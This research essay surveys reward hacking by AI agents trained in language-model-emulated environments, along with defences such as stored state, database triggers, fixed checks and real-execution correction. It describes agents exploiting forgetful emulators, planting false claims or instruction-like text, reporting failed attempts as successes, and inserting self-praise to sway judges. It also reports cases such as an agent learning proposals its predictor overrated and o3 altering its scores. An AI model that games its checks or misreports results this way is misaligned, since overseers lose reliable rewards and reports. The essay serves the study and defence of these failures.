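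An agent can also exploit an emulator that loses track of state. With a budget of $500, it might buy a $400 flight and then a $300 hotel room because the emulator never deducted the cost of the flight. Each purchase looks normal on its own, so only someone who adds them up will notice the overspending. The models in *EnvSimBench* often left out updates like this deduction. Training would reinforce any habit that made useful omissions more likely, such as spending the money early and checking the balance late. If an emulator keeps only a limited log of recent calls, training could also favor long sessions, because earlier changes drop out of the log.

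Some omissions hurt the agent, as when a login service stops treating a verified user as verified. During training, the agent learns to avoid these where it can. Over time, its sessions would contain more errors that help it and fewer that hinder it, even if the emulator made both equally often at first.

The agent can also affect the result through what it writes, such as a confident comment in its code. In their customer service experiments, Li and colleagues put the agent's latest message into the same prompt as the emulator's instructions, the reference conversations and the history. The model has to use the wording to distinguish the rules from the agent's text.

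An agent can exploit an emulator through false claims and instructions. If the agent writes that a manager has already approved a refund, the emulator may treat the approval as a fact and process the refund, whereas a real system would check its own records. The agent might also write something that reads like an instruction to the emulator about how to respond. In either case, the text stays in the history and can influence every later response. If confident claims happen to come before successes, training will make them more common, even if the agent doesn't understand why they work.

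*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) shows that attackers can cause language models that emulate computers to make wrong predictions. An agent in training may do the same without planning to, because it makes many attempts and is rewarded for the ones that work.

Finally, an agent can exploit the judge, even if the emulator makes no mistakes. It can convincingly report that a failed attempt succeeded, or fill the session with text that resembles what the judge checks for. A judge that compares the report with the tool responses should detect the false claim, but judges also make mistakes.

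The researchers tested TRUSTEE's judge, a small model called Qwen3-8B, on 410 tool-calling attempts with mostly known answers. It recognised 93% of the correct attempts, but only 72% of the attempts it approved were correct. The second figure is probably too low, because when people reviewed 20 attempts that the rule-based answer key had marked wrong, half turned out to be right. The attempts came from an ordinary model and from deliberate small changes to correct answers. None came from an agent that had spent time learning what this judge approves.

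In TRUSTEE, the same model also writes the tool responses and plays the user, so its mistakes could overlap. Suppose an emulator wrongly reports success on one attempt in 20, and a judge misses a quarter of these errors. If their errors are independent, one attempt in 80 earns undeserved reward. If they are copies of the same model and make the same errors about how the tool works, the rate could be close to one in 20.

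These risks did not prevent useful learning. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained entirely in this environment, improved from 39.9% to 46.4% on a separate test of multi-turn function calling. It also did slightly better on all three parts of τ²-Bench. If it picked up habits that worked only in the emulator, they lowered its scores by less than the rest of its training raised them.

### An emulator that praised itself

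*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides direct evidence that training can teach a model to influence a judge, although the model was an emulator, not an agent. During reinforcement learning, the emulator began to insert self-praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score without making its predictions more accurate.

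The judge had the real output, so in principle it only had to compare two texts, and it should have penalized the prediction for adding praise that the real system never produced. Judging an agent's work is usually harder, because the judge often has no correct session to compare with and has to decide whether the result is good.

The Qwen Team's response included adding program-based checks to the reward and showing the judge only the final prediction. The team gives examples of the self-praise but doesn't say how often it occurred or how much it raised the scores, which makes the problem hard to compare with the emulator's other errors.

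The habit could also cause trouble later, when an agent trains in the finished emulator. An agent would take the remark that praised the prediction to the judge as a tool's report that its command worked. If the emulator still tended to write such remarks, it would produce undeserved success messages, and the agent could learn to rely on them. The Qwen Team's agents improved on real tools after training in the emulator, so the tendency can't have been strong enough to ruin their training.

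### Can an agent predict what its simulator will reward?

One experiment found little sign that a model had learned its simulator's preferences, even though the simulator both interpreted and scored the model's text. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes that regulators later closed. A model reads the rules and writes a plan in prose. The simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, then translates the plan into actions, predicts their effects and awards points.

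In one of these environments, which involves airline tickets, the model earns points for every dollar it saves and for reaching its destination. After reinforcement learning, it proposed booking a cheaper flight that continues past the destination and skipping the last leg. Airlines now forbid this, but the simulated rules had the same gap airline rules once had.

No code runs, so the words of the plan determine the score. A plan could succeed because it exploits a real gap in the rules, or because its wording leads Gemini 3 Flash to score it higher. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues tested whether the model could predict its simulator's verdict. They collected 441 pairs of plans. Both plans in a pair came from the same prompt and stage of training, but only one had scored any points. They showed the model each pair once in each order and asked which plan would score higher.

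The model was right in 53.7% of the 882 answers, barely better than guessing. It chose the first plan 66.0% of the time when that plan was the successful one and 58.5% of the time when it wasn't. Most of its choices reflected the order of the plans, and their quality changed how often it chose the first one by only 7.5 points. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's discoveries did not come only from exploiting the simulator.

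Other results support these findings. Of the plans that training produced for the 32 historical environments, 90.85% matched a loophole that regulators had later closed. If the plans had succeeded only because of flaws in the simulator, there would be no particular reason to expect them to match real loopholes. Gemini 3 Flash also judged these matches, but it agreed with human labels on 93 of the 100 pairs that Liu and colleagues checked.

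The human checks of the simulator were a little less reassuring. Two people reviewed each of 64 plans, along with the actions that Gemini 3 Flash had identified in it. They accepted the model's reading in 89.8% of their verdicts. The 18 plans in which it had found no relevant action all passed easily, but at least one reviewer objected to 12 of the other 46. The reviewers didn't see the predicted effects or the points, so mistakes in those later steps could have gone unnoticed.

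The prediction test has a more basic limit, because a model can learn to do something that it can't predict or describe. Reinforcement learning can change what a model tends to write even if the model can't compare two finished plans. The Doom agent had 1,088 adjustable numbers and couldn't have answered any question about the game, but it learned to make fireballs vanish. A more direct test would be to reword successful plans without changing the actions and check whether the scores change.

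The training was also short. In the main run, which supplied the pairs, the model trained for ten rounds and wrote only 60 plans for each environment. Zeng and colleagues' agent kept improving with an unfamiliar customer for at least 600 steps before its score began to fall. An agent that doesn't exploit a simulator within ten rounds may still learn to do so over several hundred. Liu and colleagues also did not test agents that use tools over many steps.

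## Ways to make emulated environments harder to exploit

An agent can spend $700 from a $500 budget if the emulator doesn't account for the first purchase. It may also be able to persuade a judge to give it a good score even when the emulator makes no mistakes. These problems need different remedies, and several of the remedies bring back some of the running software that emulation was supposed to replace.

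### Supplying the state and the code

The forgotten purchase is the simplest problem to fix, because a program can store the balance outside the emulator, as Trace2Env does. *EnvSimBench* recommends also giving the emulator the tool's code at every step, which its test questions include.

This prevents errors of memory, but the emulator can still predict the wrong changes, as the large models in *EnvSimBench* usually did when a call changed the state. *EnvSimBench* therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from programs outside the test, using the results of running the code as the correct answers. This small model predicted 45.3% of all states exactly, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without reasoning. When a call changed one thing, the small model got 80% right, compared with 72% for the best large models. With four changes it got 40%, compared with 30%,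 and with five changes it got 2%.

A stored state can also preserve a mistake. If an emulator forgets to deduct the price of a $400 flight, the stored balance stays wrong, whereas an emulator that rereads the history might notice the error. Giving an emulator a program's code makes most sense when the program can't run, perhaps because it depends on a missing service, but *EnvSimBench* tests only programs that do run.

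### Gecko's checks and written state

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rehearse a task with emulated tools before it attempts the task with real ones. It needs only a description of each tool. Ordinary code first checks that the tool exists and that the inputs are complete and of the right type. A language model then looks for errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a stock-price tool requires the ticker symbol AAPL. In one test, the code caught every error of the first kind, and the language models caught 63 to 71% of the errors of meaning. Neither rejected a correct input. These checks would stop some false successes, but an invented booking number in the right format could pass both.

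After each call, a language model updates a short written summary of the state, for example from three apples in the shopping cart to two. A judge compares the summary with a checklist for the task. If the attempt fails, the agent gets the judge's comments and tries again from the original state.

On a set of multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61.0% of the time without rehearsal and 72.0% after rehearsing in Gecko. Removing the written state lowered the rehearsed score to 68.0%, and removing the judge's feedback lowered it to 61.5%. Dividing the work also seems to matter, at least for GPT-4o, since the agent scored 58.0%, worse than with no rehearsal, when Zhang and colleagues combined all of Gecko's jobs in a single prompt.

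These scores measure whether rehearsal helped, not whether the written states were correct. Gecko updates the state partly from the emulated response, so if the response wrongly confirms a booking, the state will probably include that booking. This does limited harm in Gecko's intended use, because the agent still has to do the task with real tools, but in training the agent would be rewarded for the false confirmation.

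### Environments written as code

A language model can instead write the environment's code before training begins. Song and colleagues' EnvScaler produces environments this way. Each is an ordinary program with its own data and tools. *VULCAN* builds similar programs from tool descriptions alone. Its 14 environments contain 232 tools and yielded 78,000 training examples. Training on these examples improved five models by 10.5 to 15.8% on average, depending on the evaluation setting. A tool's description usually covers its inputs and outputs better than its effects, so the model writing the program has to guess many of the rules.

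An environment written in code won't lose the record of a purchase unless the code has a bug. An agent that finds a bug can exploit it every time, but developers can read the code and, if they find the bug, fix it permanently.

EnvScaler keeps an environment if its measured accuracy is at least 85%, so the environments it keeps can still have faults. When *EnvSimBench*'s small model replaced the large models in this process, 204 environments passed instead of 191. *EnvSimBench* warns that the filter resembles the small model's training data, so the increase may not mean that the environments were better.

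Zeng and colleagues criticise programs like EnvScaler's for checking business rules separately in each function, because one forgotten check lets an invalid change through. LOGIGEN puts the rules in the database instead. A language model writes a policy, then turns it into tables and triggers. Triggers are small pieces of code that run whenever a record changes, so they can reject a booking or update a related record whichever tool the agent used. The agent can read, add and update records but can't delete them or send its own code.

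### A booking example

One of LOGIGEN's policies, for business travel, requires a manager's approval before the system issues a ticket for a flight over $1,000. Suppose an employee wants a $900 flight, and her travel request contains no flights yet. In the correct final database, the bookings table contains the flight, and the flight counter on her request has gone from 0 to 1.

LOGIGEN compares two databases, $a$ and $b$, by counting the rows that appear in only one of them:

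$$D(a,b) = \sum_{T} \left|\, \text{rows}(T,a) \mathbin{\triangle} \text{rows}(T,b) \,\right|$$

Here $T$ runs over the tables, and $\triangle$ selects the rows found in one database but not the other. The comparison ignores details such as automatic record numbers and times. At the start, $D$ is 3. The missing booking counts once, and the request counts twice because its old and new versions are different rows. The agent succeeds only if $D$ reaches 0. LOGIGEN also measures progress, in effect as $1 - D/3$ with a minimum of 0.

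| What the agent does | Rows that differ | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the $900 flight | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Books a $950 flight instead | 2 | 1/3 | No |
| Books both flights | 3 | 0 | No |
| Reports a booking without making one | 3 | 0 | No |
| Tries to issue a $1,200 ticket without approval | 3 | 0, with a penalty | No |

A confident report from the agent does not change these numbers. Booking both flights scores worse than booking only the wrong one because the extra booking also makes the counter wrong.

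The rules may still be wrong. In the travel example, the policy lets the agent write to the table of managers' approvals. Unless a trigger checks who is approving, the agent could approve its own $1,200 flight. A second language model compares the triggers with the policy, and the database confirms that they run, but neither step guarantees that the rules are right. Zeng and colleagues generated over 2,000 of these environments, far more than people could easily review.

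A bug can also make the answer key wrong. LOGIGEN has language models solve the task in the same environment and saves the resulting database as the correct answer. If the models used a loophole to skip the approval, the saved database would contain a ticket with no approval record. An agent that obtained approval properly would then fail, and one that used the loophole would pass.

Training with LOGIGEN raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-Bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. However, Zeng and colleagues didn't train a comparison agent with emulated tools, so the gain can't be attributed to the database alone.

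### Separate judges and fixed checks

A separate judge can catch an emulator's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones or has better information. In Gecko, one model often did almost everything, including planning, emulating and judging. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that the improvement couldn't be attributed to a stronger helper.

They also measured how much the emulator affected the judge. The judge rejected 87.5% of failed attempts with both real and emulated tools, but its acceptance rate for successful attempts fell from 96.7% with real tools to 91.3% with emulated ones.

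The 12.5% of failures that got through would matter more in training, especially on difficult tasks. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, about 8% of the attempts accepted with emulated tools would be failures. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the share rises to 55%:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.125}{0.9 \times 0.125 + 0.1 \times 0.913} \approx 0.55$$

This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on harder tasks. Training could raise those rates, because it would favour whatever failures the judge tends to accept.

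Lyu and colleagues give the judge specific questions to answer. They use several attempts by a stronger agent to list subgoals for each task, such as checking the logs before restoring a database. The judge decides which subgoals the agent completed, whether it asked the user for the necessary details, and whether it did anything forbidden. A persuasive summary should influence these narrow decisions less than it would an overall mark. But the judge still relies on the emulator's account, so the agent could earn credit if the emulator falsely reported that the logs had been checked.

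Fixed checks address persuasion more directly. How much they help depends on their weight in the reward. With the nine-to-one mix of judge and checking programs in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a prediction that gets both kinds of score earns

$$R = 0.9J + 0.1C$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, from 5 to 25, and $C$ is 25 or 0. Passing adds 2.5 points. A prediction that fails can make up for this if its wording raises $J$ by 2.8 points, or a little over half a mark on the judge's scale of one to five. The check makes self-praise less profitable, but it doesn't prevent it from paying.

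A stricter method is a veto, in which a failed check reduces the whole reward to zero, as a forbidden action does in Lyu and colleagues' system. No amount of praise can then make up for the failure. But if the check is wrong, an honest attempt gets no reward, so vetoes suit simple facts, such as whether a booking exists in a database, better than questions with many acceptable answers.

### Testing with a different emulator

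Some tricks work because of one model's peculiarities, and switching models can expose them. Take the earlier agent whose honest method works 60% of the time and whose shortcut works 80% of the time, but only in its training emulator. If it uses each for half its attempts, it scores 70% there and 30% in reality. Suppose the developer tests it in a second emulator, where the shortcut succeeds at rate $q$. The score there is

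$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5q = 0.3 + 0.5q$$

If the second emulator always rejects the shortcut, the agent scores 30% and the problem is obvious. But if the second emulator makes the same mistake as the first, the agent scores 70% and the test does not detect the problem.

Developers can also alternate between emulators during training. If the shortcut works in only one of $K$ equally used emulators, its average success rate is $0.8/K$. With two emulators, that is 40%, and the honest method becomes the better choice. But if the honest method works only 5% of the time, the developer would need more than 16 emulators, so this approach helps least on the tasks where agents have the most to gain from cheating.

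Language models also share many mistakes. In *EnvSimBench*, for example, models from different companies made the same errors about the login service and the wildlife sightings. An agent that exploited such an error could score equally well with all of them. The models were probably trained on similar text, and they received the same prompt. If the prompt mentions the user's goal, every emulator may tend to grant it, so a useful test should vary the instructions as well as the model.

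Zeng and colleagues' work with emulated customers provides evidence that this kind of test works, because using a second model revealed a decline that didn't show up with the first. They suggest extending the test to customers who interrupt, make mistakes or have different personalities. For tools, a deliberately different test would use something other than a language model, such as a small program that implements the rules most relevant to the task.

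### Correcting predictions with real results

Errors that every model shares can only be detected by comparing the models' outputs with something outside the models. Several projects in 2026 actually ran a small part of an agent's work and used the results to correct a predictor. Most of these predictors estimate the scores of machine-learning experiments, not the responses of tools, but the agent has a similar incentive to exploit their errors.

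Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents to write programs for data-science competitions. Running each program takes a lot of computing time, so their method, WMRL, asks a language model to predict its score. About 10% of the groups of attempts also run for real. For these, WMRL has both a predicted score $\hat r$ and a real score $r$, which it relates by

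$$\hat r = r + b + \xi$$

where $b$ is the predictor's systematic error and $\xi$ is random error. To reduce $b$, WMRL fits a curve from predicted to real scores. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 really average 0.5, later predictions of 0.8 become 0.5. To reduce the effect of $\xi$, it gives the real groups more weight, which increases when the corrected predictions become less accurate.

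The next table shows a 9-billion-parameter agent's average leaderboard percentile in competitions it had not trained on.

| Training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real scores only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predicted scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predicted and real scores, no correction | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| WMRL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Adding real results alone helped little, so the corrections account for most of the improvement. WMRL's lead over training on real scores is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance, but WMRL used less than a third of the computing time.

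WMRL's curve uses only the predicted score, so it can't identify an individual exploit. Suppose honest programs have a predicted score of 0.8 and actually earn 0.8, while an equal number of flattering programs have a predicted score of 0.9 and actually earn 0.2. The curve can't reverse the order of two predictions, so the best it can do is give both kinds 0.5. Both kinds then score the same in the predicted groups, and the honest programs score higher only in the real groups.

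*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without correction. Its system, LM2LM, trains an agent to propose better ways of training small language models. GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each proposal will help, using a list of real experiments in its prompt. Testing every proposal in a training run of this size could take over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

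In one version, the list stayed fixed at 100 experiments. Early in training, the predictor chose the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128, this had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing, because the agent had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. One was a change of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, for a model called NanoChat. The predictor wrongly predicted that this change would help, when it actually did harm. By step 64, the agent included it in 79% of its NanoChat proposals, up from 30%.

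LM2LM periodically runs the agent's highest-rated proposals and adds the results to the list. After the first round, the share of proposals with the bad optimizer fell to 8%. The predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. The whole process used 200 real experiments by step 96 and cost about $56,000, including training.

Lin and colleagues measured how much the agent's proposals improved a model's prediction of text, in bits per byte. The average gain was 0.0171 with LM2LM, 0.0148 with 100 extra random experiments added at the start, and 0.0108 with checks of random proposals during training. The random checks oddly did worse than the extra experiments at the start, so these exact differences may not be reliable. But checking the highest-rated proposals makes sense, because an agent that exploits a predictor will produce proposals that the predictor rates too highly.

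### Choosing what to run

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an emulated terminal. Its 4-billion-parameter model predicts everything a machine-learning program will print, including error messages. The model matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general model tested. However, the *MLE-World* model had been trained on other programs for the same tasks.

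The system runs a program when the predictor's confidence is low. It also runs any program with a new best predicted score, however confident the predictor is. The second rule matters more for preventing exploitation, because a predictor can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Ko and colleagues used the system to search for good programs, not to train an agent, so they didn't test whether an agent would learn to avoid the checks.

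In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model on real runs to choose the better of two programs without predicting their output. This cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, with little or no loss in score. It also removes false output as a source of error, but an agent in an emulated shell needs output to decide what to type next. An agent could also learn to write programs that the model overrates.

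Another option is to start each emulated session from a point in a real one. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, MBPO, that limits a model's errors by predicting only a few steps from a real starting point. If the error rate is at most 2% per step, the upper bound on the chance of divergence falls from 55% over 40 steps to under 10% over five. However, shorter sessions give the agent less practice at long tasks.

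If the environment emulates a shell, a developer could replay some of the agent's successful sessions in a suitable container and compare the results. If 1% of the successful sessions used a shortcut, 100 random replays would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. This check is impossible when the emulated software doesn't exist yet.

### What real execution brings back

Every real check gives up some containment, and how much depends on what runs.

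| Method | What runs for real | What the developer has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator with stored state | A program that updates a record | That program |
| LOGIGEN | A generated database | The database and its tools |
| Gecko with real lookups | Tools that only read data | Private data and outgoing requests |
| LM2LM | Another model's implementation of the agent's proposal | The training machines |
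| WMRL | The agent's own program | The container and the scoring program |

Gecko's partly real mode is a compromise between real and emulated tools. In its τ²-Bench tests, lookups went to the benchmark's database, while Gecko emulated any call that would change a record. The lookups can't delete anything, but with a live service they could expose private data. They also wouldn't reflect emulated changes, so if the agent cancelled a booking and then looked it up, the database would still show it as active.

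Running only 10% of an agent's programs for real reduces the number of chances to do damage, but a single destructive program can still do it, so the containers need the same protection as if every program ran for real. The real runs also aren't typical, because LM2LM's selection includes the proposals most likely to exploit an error.

Real scoring also makes older exploits possible again. If an agent wrote a program that read the answers or changed its score, as o3 did in METR's tests, WMRL would treat the false score as correct and adjust its predictions to match. The agent would then earn undeserved reward in the predicted groups too, even though none of those programs ran.
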